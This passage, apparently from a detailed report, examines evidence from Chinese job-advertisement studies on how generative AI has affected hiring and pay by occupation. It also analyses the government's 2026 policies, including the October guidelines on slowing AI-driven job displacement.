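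The number of advertisements in the data rose from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because coverage of the platforms improved, so the researchers compared each occupation's share of advertisements. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026, more exposed occupations lost share, with a slope of −1.33 for the logarithm of the share. If one occupation's exposure score is 0.1 higher than another's, its advertisements should have fallen by about 12% relative to the other's.

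That is an average with many exceptions. The correlation is −0.25, so exposure explains only about 6% of the differences between occupations. Comparing January to April 2024 with the same months of 2026 rules out a seasonal effect and gives a slightly steeper slope of −1.46. The overall change in advertised work was small. Its average exposure fell by 0.012, or about 3%, while the share of on-site and manual work grew.

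Mentions of exposed tasks fell more slowly than advertisements for exposed occupations, with a slope of −0.83. Chen and colleagues found that this is largely because occupations whose advertisements held up also mention those tasks. This can happen without employers moving any tasks into other jobs. Suppose 50 advertisements for copywriters and 50 for nurses mention writing reports. If advertisements for copywriters fall by 40% and those for nurses stay level, mentions of report writing fall by only 20%, although no nurse has taken on a copywriter's work. Within the occupations that survived, advertisements hadn't systematically dropped the exposed tasks.

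### ShanghaiTech's stronger claims

ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) attributes much more of the change to AI. It uses the same list of tasks, the same 1,267 occupations and the same slope of −1.33, so it isn't an independent study. But it interprets the slower decline of tasks as a sign that work has spread into other jobs, which Chen's team found little support for.

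A ShanghaiTech University study compares occupations highly exposed to AI with on-site jobs with little exposure, starting from late 2023. The gap in advertisements was 2.6% in 2024, 30.1% in 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026. Copywriting, translation, basic customer service and junior software jobs had the largest cumulative losses.

The 30.1% is a relative gap. If advertisements for exposed jobs fell by 10% and those for on-site jobs rose by 29%, the gap would be about 30%. Demand for nurses and carers can rise because the population is ageing, but the calculation would still count that rise towards AI's effect.

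Adoption was also too low for AI to easily explain the whole gap. Research that Li and Wang cite found that about 25% of Chinese listed companies had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025. Large companies adopt it more often, so adopters might normally place, say, 40% of all advertisements for exposed jobs. They would then have had to cut those advertisements by three-quarters to cause a 30% fall by themselves. Some employees use AI on their own, and some managers cut jobs because they expect AI to improve, but a weak economy probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

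The ShanghaiTech University paper also concludes that models' abilities have not changed drastically, because its estimate of the share of work AI could take over has stayed between 35% and 42%. The scores can't support that conclusion. A single model scored every task once, in 2026, so the estimate can change only when the mix of advertised jobs changes, however fast AI improves.

About one in four advertisements in early 2026 was reportedly for a job with high exposure to AI and little need for human judgement or trust. This group includes telephone customer service but not Java programming. The distinction makes sense, but the score for human involvement is the weak point. When 14 AI models rated the same items, they agreed less about this score than about any of the other 12 qualities that Chen and colleagues measured.

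### What happened to advertised pay

The most carefully designed study of pay is *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,995,615 job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Five language models scored each occupation's exposure to generative AI, and the researchers calculated an average for each neighbourhood. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pay in more exposed neighbourhoods with the change in less exposed ones. For example, if pay fell by 10% in the more exposed neighbourhoods and rose by 3% in the less exposed ones, the estimated effect would be −13 percentage points.

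After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, advertised pay fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how much neighbourhoods typically differ. Controlling for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump did not shrink the effect. It was strongest in 2023, at 17.5%. The estimate for 2024 is about 10%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

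This finding is open to doubt because pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The effect was also largest when few Chinese companies could have reorganised their work around language models. And a neighbourhood's average pay can fall because its best-paid vacancies disappear, even if no remaining job pays less.

Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan's study of part-time work, which Li and Wang describe, looks more closely at individual occupations. It covers over five million advertisements from July 2022 to June 2023. Daily pay fell by about 19.9% in exposed work such as translation, programming, design, writing and web editing. Zhang and Jiang attributed the fall to weaker demand from employers and found no short-term surge in the number of workers. But China began lifting its Covid restrictions about a week after ChatGPT came out. Restaurants and shops then needed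 temporary staff, which could have made pay for online work look worse by comparison.

In *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, a discussion paper from the IZA research network, Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) counted 1.6 million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2016 to 2024 and linked the city totals to a household survey with 6,905 observations of workers' pay. In a given city, 1,000 more AI advertisements were associated with wages 0.2 to 0.3% higher, or about 100 to 145 yuan a year for the average worker in the sample.

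This doesn't contradict the Beijing result. The survey data end in 2022, so they capture almost none of the effects of ChatGPT and its successors. Fang's team also measured companies' hiring of AI specialists, which can bring money into a city, whereas the Beijing researchers measured how much of the existing work AI could do.

### Women's jobs

In the same IZA paper, only women's wages rose, by about 0.5 to 0.7% per 1,000 advertisements. In *从自动化、信息化到人工智能* (2025), Li Lixing and Mo Yiqing found that women held a relatively large share of the jobs most exposed to AI, while men held more of the jobs exposed to industrial robots. They also found that the gender pay gap had narrowed where AI exposure was higher.

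Both results mostly concern older forms of AI that sorted data or made predictions. If language models now reduce hiring in the same occupations, women could lose more than men for the same reason they previously gained. None of these studies shows whether that has happened in China.

### Entry-level hiring

In June 2026 Zhang Dandan told Caixin that AI was holding back entry-level hiring more than it was removing existing jobs (*AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). She said that companies prefer to freeze recruitment and that many people who lose their jobs soon find others. She was speaking about the global labour market, where the best evidence comes from the United States. Payroll records there show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 13% in relative terms, while employment of more experienced workers held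 steady or grew.

The evidence for China is less direct. A ShanghaiTech University study found that exposure to AI was associated with a much steeper fall in advertisements asking for one to three years' experience than in those asking for five to ten. By pay, the fall was steepest at 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, the most common pay band, which includes about a third of all advertisements. Above 12,000 yuan, more exposed jobs gained. So the losses were concentrated in ordinary junior office jobs, and the worst-paid jobs were less affected. However, someone with two years' experience isn't quite a beginner, and about half of all advertisements ask for no experience.

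Employers also asked for more education and experience, and offered higher pay, in the year after Chinese language models appeared than in the year before, according to a comparison of listed companies' advertisements in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响* (Liao, Guo and Zhao, 2026). *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工* (Liu, Zhang and Tian, 2025) examined advertisements from 2014 to 2024. It found that, among workers with little education or experience, companies more exposed to AI recruited fewer full-time staff and more flexible workers, so a graduate may still find work at such a company, but with less security.

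Data on applications are consistent with this. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, more people applied for jobs highly exposed to AI and employers answered a smaller share of applications. This alone doesn't prove that companies hired less. If an employer answers 100 of 1,000 applicants and later 100 of 1,500, each applicant's chance of an answer falls from 10% to under 7%, even though the number of answers stays the same.

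The competition extends well beyond jobs exposed to AI. In *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告* (2025), Zhang's team and Zhaopin also examined 1.62 million matches between applicants and vacancies from January 2021 to July 2025. Nearly 60% of people whose applications were likely to lead to a hire had more education than the job required. Those aged 16 to 24 were among the most affected. This mismatch has eased in highly exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, perhaps because higher requirements deter some applicants.

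The first half of Zhang's claim is therefore plausible for China, though Li and Wang listed it as an open question in August 2026. Advertisements don't record dismissals, so they can't test the second half. Zhang supports it by citing stable employment and unemployment rates, but these are weak evidence in China because laid-off workers who become drivers count as employed.

### Do new AI jobs make up for the losses?

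Advertisements for AI jobs on Boss Zhipin rose by 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). At these rates, there were about 2.58 times as many in 2025 as in 2022.

These rates, like Zhaopin's 73% rise in roles that need language-model skills, are reported without a starting number. If AI jobs made up 1,000 of every 100,000 advertisements in 2022, the growth would add 1,580, which would offset a fall of only 1.6% in all other advertisements. AI jobs would need to have made up about 6% of advertisements in 2022 to offset a 10% fall.

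Other evidence suggests that the growth started from a low base. Fang and colleagues found that AI-related advertisements collapsed around 2020 and by 2024 had still not regained their 2018–19 peak, so part of the later growth is a recovery. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University found that jobs for language-model and robotics specialists grew, while jobs in older specialities such as recommendation systems fell. Jobs for algorithm engineers as a whole declined.

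AI companies also employ few people. Moonshot AI has about 300 staff, MiniMax over 400 and Zhipu over 1,000, according to the summary of Caixin's article. New graduates with doctorates from top universities can earn over 3 million yuan a year training language models, but such jobs are little help to dismissed customer service workers. A careers adviser at a leading university told Caixin that graduate hiring and pay were falling overall.

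AI can also create jobs that don't have AI in their title. Hu Lianyi and colleagues, whose study is also in Li and Wang's review, estimated that AI added a net 1.14 million vacancies between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of the growth on the platform they studied. That period ended before ChatGPT's release, and nobody has published a similar estimate for later years.

### What advertisements leave out

As with programmers, the number of advertisements doesn't measure how many people found work. An employer may repeat an advertisement that attracted nobody, or use one to fill ten posts. Advertised pay is only an offer, and doesn't show whether existing staff have had a pay cut.

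Contractors are largely absent from job advertisements. An internet company can end a contractor's assignment without reducing the number of advertised vacancies, because it may never have advertised the position. Couriers do appear in advertisements, but platforms that constantly lose couriers have to keep recruiting, so a large number of courier vacancies can reflect high turnover as well as growth.

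Online advertisements also overrepresent office work and big cities. The table compares Chen and colleagues' data with the 2020 census.

| Industry | Share of advertisements | Share of employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information and software | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Leasing and business services | 13.2% | 2.7% |
| Manufacturing | 26.4% | 18.1% |
| Construction | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Transport and logistics | 1.4% | 5.0% |
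| Agriculture | 0.0% | 20.6% |

A 10% fall in software advertisements would reduce total advertisements by 1.3%, but a 10% fall in software jobs would reduce total employment by only 0.17%. Percentages from recruitment platforms therefore exaggerate the effect on the whole workforce when office jobs decline.

The exposure indices also cover only what language models can do. ShanghaiTech University counts freight drivers among the occupations that AI threatens least, although robovans already do much of their work on fixed routes.

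### AI or the slowdown?

A weak economy can produce the same pattern without AI. Suppose a property developer sells fewer flats and stops recruiting sales staff, accountants and copywriters, while a hospital continues to recruit nurses and cleaners. The developer's vacancies score higher on the exposure index than the hospital's, so a researcher would find that exposed jobs had declined more. Companies in other industries may also cut back on office staff first, since a shop can operate without a copywriter.

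Chen and colleagues partly tested this. When they left out property, construction, and information and software, the average exposure of advertised work still fell, so the slump in these three industries can't be the whole explanation. But weak demand affects other industries too, and the researchers think an economic cycle would explain their results as well as new technology would.

*Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026) uses about 67 million advertisements from 2019 to 2024 to make a tighter comparison. It follows the same companies over time and removes changes common to all companies in a city in a given year. Companies whose routine tasks were more exposed to AI asked for a smaller share of routine office skills. A citywide slump can't explain this, but a slump in one industry still could. The researchers used patents to measure what AI could do. They didn't observe whether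 a company used AI, and they didn't separate language models from older AI.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know when each company started using AI and how its sales changed. They could then compare, for example, two insurers in the same city with equally stable business, only one of which had introduced AI to assess claims. If that insurer stopped recruiting junior assessors and the other didn't, AI would be the likely reason. But well-managed companies may adopt AI earlier and also recruit differently, so the best test would use companies that got access earlier by chance.

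The effect of the AI Plus initiative itself is even harder to isolate. The Peking University, Beijing and IZA studies all use data from before the campaign began in August 2025. Chen's comparison covers well over two years, but only the last eight months come after the campaign began. ShanghaiTech's estimated gap was smaller in early 2026 than in 2025, which does not suggest that the campaign accelerated the losses, but four months is too short a period to be sure.

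Chongqing's accounting rule could provide a test because it favours AI spending only at city-owned companies. For example, researchers could compare advertisements for junior accountants in Chongqing and in a similar city without such a rule, before and after the rule took effect.

| Change in advertisements | City-owned companies | Private companies | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chongqing | −20% | −12% | −8 points |
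| Similar city | −13% | −11% | −2 points |

The economy and the general spread of AI affect both cities. City-owned companies may also be cutting back everywhere, which the second row would capture. The remaining difference of six percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect if the two cities had developed similarly beforehand. Monthly advertisement data for such a test exist, but researchers would have to match the advertisements to the companies' owners.

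### The occupations ranked

The ranking below is based on how strongly job advertisements supported the claim that AI had reduced demand for human workers as of early December 2026, not on how many jobs were lost. It omits short-drama actors and film crews because these studies don't cover people hired for a few days at a time.

| Rank | Occupation | Evidence from advertisements | Main reason for doubt |
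| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Translators, editors and copywriters | Highest reported exposure; lower part-time pay soon after ChatGPT; among the largest falls in vacancies | Translator recruitment had partly recovered by 2026 |
| 2 | Designers | Part of the group whose part-time pay fell; fewer vacancies on Zhaopin in early 2026 | Companies also cut advertising budgets |
| 3 | Customer service staff | Among the largest falls in ShanghaiTech's data; fewer vacancies on Zhaopin | No comparison of companies with and without AI |
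| 4 | Junior programmers | Lower part-time pay for programming; large falls in junior software vacancies | Boss Zhipin had more software-engineer postings in early 2026 |
| 5 | Accountants and office administrators | Fairly high exposure; a smaller share of vacancies by 2024 | Weak business reduces the same jobs |
| 6 | Sales staff | The largest reported fall in share by 2024 | The housing slump and weak consumer spending |
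| 7 | Couriers and drivers | Very little; on-site work gained share | The indices ignore driverless vehicles |

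## What the government says about AI and jobs

China's labour ministry promised on 27 January 2026 to issue a document on how AI affects employment, according to *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026). The October 2026 guidelines, published almost nine months later, appear to be that document. Officials returned to the subject several times in between.

| 2026 | Document or event | What it added on AI and jobs | Whom it binds |
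| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Government work report | A promise to adapt employment policy to AI | Nobody in particular |
| 17 April | Draft ethics guidelines for AI applications | Developers should not make replacing workers their main aim | Nobody |
| 17 June | Employment-first plan | Tracking of the jobs that AI creates and destroys | Officials |
| 10 October | Press conference with the labour ministry | An initiative on AI and jobs, and more new occupations | Nobody |
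| 23 October | October 2026 guidelines | Slower displacement, risk assessments, a buffer period | Officials, but not employers |

### From promises to instructions

In its March 2026 work report, an annual statement to parliament, the government promised more effective support for jobs and new businesses through "better adaptation to the development of AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Gulf Times reported that officials hoped for new jobs at the time, but the promise is not a forecast that AI will add jobs, and the Xinhua article gives no estimate of how many AI would create or destroy.

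On 17 April, TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, opened a ten-day consultation on ethics guidelines for AI applications. Under the draft, developers should not build AI applications primarily to replace human employment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026).

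The word "primary" makes the jobs clause easy for developers to avoid. A company that sells customer service chatbots can say that its main aim is faster answers, even if every client buys the product to cut staff. Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026) reports that the committee issued the final version on 19 May as a "principle-based and reference technical document", but doesn't mention the jobs clause. Even if the clause survived, it adds no legal duty, because the guideline creates no new rules, as SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) points out.

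The employment-first plan, which the State Council published on 17 June, carries more weight because it instructs governments across the country. It tells the state to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*. The Chinese text of the plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), also sets a limit by making it the "bottom line" to avoid large-scale unemployment. According to Zhang Ying's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal commentary on the October guidelines, the plan says officials should assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and it announces one programme to create jobs with AI and another to help people change occupation.

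In the same plan, the State Council told officials to press ahead with AI Plus, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). The plan also prioritised stable employment in labour-intensive industries, according to Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. So it already contained both aims that the October guidelines are meant to combine.

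At the press conference on 10 October, vice-minister Li Zhong announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI and said China would actively address the technology's impact. In its report on the event, Xinhua described the overall employment situation as stable, citing 10.52 million new urban jobs in nine months, or 87.7% of the annual target, but did not specify how many were related to AI.

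Document No. 11, issued in August 2025, covered AI's effect on jobs in one paragraph. By October 2026 the government had issued a separate document on the subject, and one of the tasks it lists is to "slow" displacement. Officials now admit more openly that some people lose their jobs because of AI, but they haven't made the spread of AI conditional on protecting those people or imposed any new legal duty on private employers.

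The October guidelines consist of 18 tasks, but they are separate from an 18-point action plan that a State Council group approved on 30 April. The action plan deals largely with shocks from abroad, such as trade wars (Li, 2026, *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment*).

### Cai Fang's warning

Before the campaign began, Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the case for acting early. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), he argues that AI creates and destroys jobs, but that the new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and may come later.

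The delay does harm even if new jobs eventually replace all the lost ones. Suppose companies in a city remove 1,000 office jobs at the start of one year, and new businesses add 250 jobs at the start of each of the next four years. By then the city has as many jobs as before, but its people have together lost 2,500 years of work. Some will also have spent their savings or become too old for employers who want recent experience.

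Cai doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. In his view, the balance depends on what people develop AI for. Employing fewer people is only one way to raise productivity, and higher productivity isn't the only purpose of a new technology. A hospital, for instance, could use the same software to employ fewer nurses or to help its nurses notice complications sooner. Cai therefore wants law and policy to influence developers from the start, so that replacing workers isn't their motive. TC260's draft took a similar position a year later, though there is no evidence that Cai influenced it.

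At the 2026 Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, Cai said that China may be in a short quiet period before AI affects employment more strongly. He wants the government to use this time to prepare. *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (Zhu Yanran, 2026) lists Cai's four proposals: make access to AI equal, steer its development, reform institutions to fit it, and build up industries, including many services, where productivity is low but demand grows strongly when prices fall.

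Whether such an industry gains jobs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose AI takes over physiotherapists' paperwork, so that each can treat 12 patients a day instead of 10, and the price of a session falls. Clinics then need about 8% more physiotherapists if patient numbers rise by 30%, but about 8% fewer if they rise by only 10%.

Cai also argues that it is becoming harder to tell whether a person lost a job through individual misfortune or a change in the whole economy. A benefit only for victims of AI would require officials to decide this case by case, and the stories of laid-off programmers show how difficult that is. He concludes that social protection should cover everyone. According to the introduction to Cai in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he has elsewhere called for reform of household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home.

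The usual objection to worries about job losses is that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. Chinese scholars have been debating this as "Engels' pause", named after the period of the Industrial Revolution when productivity rose quickly while workers stayed poor. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, calls the pause a passing phase and blames the way people organised production, not the machines. A passing phase can still last longer than a person's working life, so the objection is a stronger reply to the claim that there will be too few new jobs than to the claim that they will come too late.

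Liu Xiaozhong (2026), in *一财社论：先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界*, an editorial for the business news outlet Yicai, disputes that AI is already doing much harm. Liu writes that nobody has seen large-scale replacement in software, the industry AI reached first, and that the fear is mostly speculation. Demand for software engineers on Boss Zhipin held up until April 2026, but Liu doesn't discuss the front-end and test developers who lost their jobs when companies merged their roles. Cai's claim is only about what may happen, and job advertisements can't yet confirm it because they don't separate the effect of AI from that of the slowdown.

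### New occupations and retraining

Officials respond to job losses mainly by saying that AI also creates new kinds of work, for which people can retrain. China added 72 occupations to its official classification in five years, including AI trainer, and has announced 11 more in 2026. Wu Liduo of the labour ministry said on 10 October that the ministry would set up a regular procedure for identifying new occupations. The ministry also plans to write or revise more than 200 occupational standards by 2030.

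Listing an occupation in the classification helps people get certificates and colleges design courses, but it doesn't create vacancies. Some of these occupations existed before officials named them. If the ministry recognises "AI trainer" and 1,000 translators who already correct machine output start to use the title, the number of jobs stays the same.

China is short of AI and robotics technicians. *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), a commentary carried by the news site Huanqiu, cites 3.5 openings for every qualified AI technician and 5.2 for every robotics technician. But it gives no totals, so the ratios don't show how many jobs are open. If China had 35,000 openings for AI technicians and 10,000 people to fill them, retraining could find work for at most 25,000 more. A customer service agent would also need much more than a short course to qualify.

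The government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025, according to *聚焦稳就业保权益* (2026), another article on Huanqiu, and the ministry's plans for 2026 include a drive for AI skills. The June plan's target of 10 million places a year is lower than the 2025 total, so any extra help for people displaced by AI would have to come from changing what the courses teach or who attends them.

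The 11 million also counts course places, so a person who takes two courses appears twice. It doesn't measure how many participants found work. A useful test would compare participants with similar people who had no training. If 60 of 100 laid-off designers have jobs a year after a course, compared with 55 of 100 who didn't take one, the course has helped about five people, since the other 55 would probably have found work anyway.

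In June 2026 JD.com announced a plan to send 700,000 front-line workers, in batches, to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang Ying writes, without giving a source, that such jobs are expected to absorb only about 10,000 people, or one in 70. Even if the true number were five times higher, 650,000 trainees would still need other work. JD.com deserves some credit for offering the training before the robots arrive, and it can afford to, but few employers have as much money.

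Universities adapt even more slowly. Zhu Yonghua (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, cites research from ShanghaiTech University that found a correlation of only 0.23 between a degree's popularity with new students and employers' demand four years later. Popularity at enrolment therefore accounts for about 5% of the differences in later demand. So applicants' interest in AI degrees, which leads universities to rush to open them, is little reason to expect jobs for the graduates in 2030. Zhu recommends training people for tasks that require judgement on the spot and someone to take responsibility, instead of teaching everyone to use AI tools.

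Retraining can still be worth paying for, since some people will gain from it and the shortages are real. But officials haven't published anything showing that it can make up for the jobs AI removes. Zhou, the quality supervisor whose case the Hangzhou court published, was already skilled at working with language models, but Zhang Ying says he went more than a year without finding a comparable job.

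### What the October 2026 guidelines ask for

The State Council's General Office dated the guidelines 16 October and published them a week later as *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026). The 18 tasks fall into six areas:

- creating jobs with AI
- introducing AI in ways that protect employment
- education and training
- employment services
- workers' rights, social insurance and pay
- monitoring of risks

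The table covers the measures that matter most to people whose work AI could take over. It follows the full Chinese text published by Yicai.

| Measure | Who has to act | How binding it is | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job-risk assessment of AI projects | Officials who review the projects | An instruction to officials, with no penalty | Not stated |
| AI first where labour is short or work is dangerous | No agency named | A priority that leaves other uses open | Not stated |
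| Careful pace in labour-intensive industries | No agency named | No limits or dates | Not stated |
| Advance notice and an unemployment buffer period | Employers | Voluntary | Not stated, presumably the employer |
| AI training | Local governments, colleges, training centres | Partly instruction, partly encouragement | Not stated |
| Advice and job offers for displaced workers | Employment services | An instruction, within existing rules | Not stated |
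| Unemployment benefit, in full and on time | Insurance authorities | Yes, for insured people who qualify | Unemployment insurance |
| Pensions and injury cover for platform workers | Governments | Encouragement and a larger pilot | Not stated |
| A survey of AI's effects on employment | Governments and research institutes | An instruction to officials | Partly existing research funds |

**Risk assessment.** When officials review an AI project that could have a large impact in a field where the state controls market access, they must also assess the risk to jobs. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe this as a move away from dealing with layoffs only after they happen. The wording also supports Geopolitechs' view that, under the August 2025 jobs clause, officials should assess how AI applications affect jobs.

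The rule suits robotaxis and robovans. Before a city licenses 500 more robotaxis, its officials could count the taxi drivers in the districts the robotaxis would serve and estimate the drivers' losses. A coding agent needs no licence, so there is no review to add an assessment to. For projects outside the controlled fields, the General Office asks only for assessments that fit "actual conditions", which leaves local officials free to do very little.

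A bad result doesn't stop a project either, because the General Office tells the relevant departments to arrange help for people who have to change jobs, but doesn't tell them to refuse approval. It also doesn't define a "large" impact or explain how to measure one. Zhang Ying adds that officials will miss many losses if they rely on companies to report them. If three people with AI can do the work of ten, the post still exists, and an employer can describe the seven departures as a reorganisation.

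The General Office's preference for using AI first in dangerous work and work short of labour repeats the jobs clause of August 2025, but its instruction to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries is new. It doesn't define these industries, but the term normally suggests clothing factories, restaurants or parcel sorting. Software companies, translation agencies and design studios would hardly qualify, even though the evidence from job advertisements that AI is affecting jobs is strongest for the kind of work they do. The new instruction therefore gives less protection to the workers AI seems to have affected first than to those it may affect later.

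The General Office "encourages" employers to "explore" a buffer period, in which they warn affected staff before a large rollout of AI and help them move to other work. Employers can ignore this without breaking any rule. The AI-generated summary of Zhang and Fan's article wrongly lists advance notice as a requirement.

The guidelines don't specify how long the buffer period should be, and it would have to exceed the 30 days' notice in the Labor Contract Law to add much. For a company that wants to replace 100 customer service agents earning 6,000 yuan a month each, every month of delay would cost 600,000 yuan in wages, minus the cost of running the AI. A rival that offers no buffer would save that money. Unless the government shares the cost or makes the buffer compulsory, employers will be less likely to offer one the more pressure they are under to save.

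The General Office wants local governments to match training courses to the demand for AI skills and invite graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed to take them. It says displaced workers who meet existing eligibility conditions should get career advice, training and job offers. It also wants employment services and labour dispute arbitration to use more AI.

The government will encourage couriers and drivers who work through platforms to join the pension scheme for urban employees, and will expand a pilot scheme that covers injuries at work. Both would be useful, but neither replaces the income of a driver who loses orders to a robovan. Only insured people can get unemployment benefit, and a courier without an employment contract is unlikely to be insured. The General Office doesn't say how platforms and workers should split the pension contributions.

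The promised survey of AI's effects on jobs could be the most valuable measure. Officials are to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how employers' demands change. The monthly labour survey can't do this because its questionnaire has no option for people who lost their jobs to software. If the new survey asks employers when they adopted AI and follows the same firms for several years, it could also help to separate AI's effect from that of a weak economy. The guidelines set no starting date and don't require officials to publish the results.

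The document includes no new budget for any of these measures, but it is more specific about support for companies. Qualifying AI firms can get special loans meant for businesses that keep or add staff, and state investment funds are to back the industry. Some of this money may create jobs, but none is set aside to give translators or programmers an income while they retrain. Liu Enzhi, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that social insurance should give people a stable income during such a transition, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

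The guidelines are not a law, so an employee can't sue a company for having no buffer period. Their influence will come from what agencies approve and subsidise, and perhaps from judges who refer to them. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to make the assessments a requirement in practice within one or two years, and advises companies to start recording how each AI project affects jobs. The sequence from January to October makes this forecast plausible.

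### When jobs and AI targets conflict

On 21 October, two days before the guidelines came out, National Business Daily reported in a headline, linked below its article on the guidelines, that the general offices of the Party and the State Council had called for the full implementation of AI Plus. The first of the 18 tasks is likewise for officials to carry out the campaign in depth. The General Office expects AI to spread quickly and job displacement to slow, but it gives officials no rule for cases where they can't achieve both.

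Local targets have meanwhile become firmer. On 31 July the government of Chongqing issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which calls for a penetration rate above 90% for new smart terminals and agents by 2030. It also sets a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. Officials there can report progress on both targets every year, but there is no numerical target for caution in labour-intensive industries.

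Officials' employment targets don't resolve the conflict. The national targets for 2026 include the ceiling for urban unemployment and a goal that amounts to about 12 million new urban jobs. A programmer who becomes a Didi driver doesn't count against either. A city could therefore meet its AI and employment targets while hundreds of its programmers moved into worse-paid work.

The coordination may not help much either. The General Office assigns it to the labour authorities and to the development and reform departments, whose national body, the NDRC, also runs AI Plus. Giving one department both tasks could make compromises easier, but it could also mean that the officials who report on AI adoption decide how seriously to take the damage to jobs.

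Officials can often avoid the conflict between spreading AI and protecting jobs by first promoting products such as inspection robots for mines, software for short-staffed clinics and new AI phones. These may all count towards the 90% target, which is loosely worded and does not favour agents that replace accountants.

A harder case is a company that applies to run 300 robovans in a district with 400 goods drivers. If each van does one driver's work, approving them all at once would put about 300 people out of work. But if 80 drivers retire or leave every year, the official could license 80 vans a year. All 300 would then be on the road in just under four years, in time for the 2030 deadline, without forcing any drivers out. This fits the instruction to control the pace, and the official could get the number of drivers from the risk assessment. However, customers would wait longer for cheap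 deliveries, and people who might have become drivers would lose that chance.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at an information centre under the NDRC, wants the government to regulate unnecessary replacement of workers that brings society no benefit, which would give officials a way to choose between projects. This could apply to the music platforms that dismissed the people who sorted their songs, since the remaining staff had to take over the sorting. However, officials would rarely know in advance that a replacement would bring no benefit. They can withhold subsidies and publicity from a private company, but they can't forbid it to use an AI agent.

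The June plan is clearer about large job losses, because the State Council made avoiding large-scale unemployment its bottom line. The October guidelines also add AI to the risks covered by the government's emergency planning for mass unemployment. An official who reads the documents together would probably let AI spread by default and intervene when layoffs are big enough to threaten stability. Under that reading, the government would quickly help 3,000 workers dismissed from one factory but give little attention to 3,000 translators and designers who lose work one or two at a time.

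Government statements since October are mixed. In November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng praised agents that review contracts, which is neither dangerous work nor obviously short of labour. On 30 November, a national ethics committee published guidance for developers of intelligent robots, according to the People's Daily report *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026). The committee wants robots to serve human well-being, and people to be able to intervene and make the final decisions about what robots do. The guidance is for reference only, and the report doesn't mention employment. A warehouse could follow the advice on human control and still replace every worker except one supervisor who can stop the robots.
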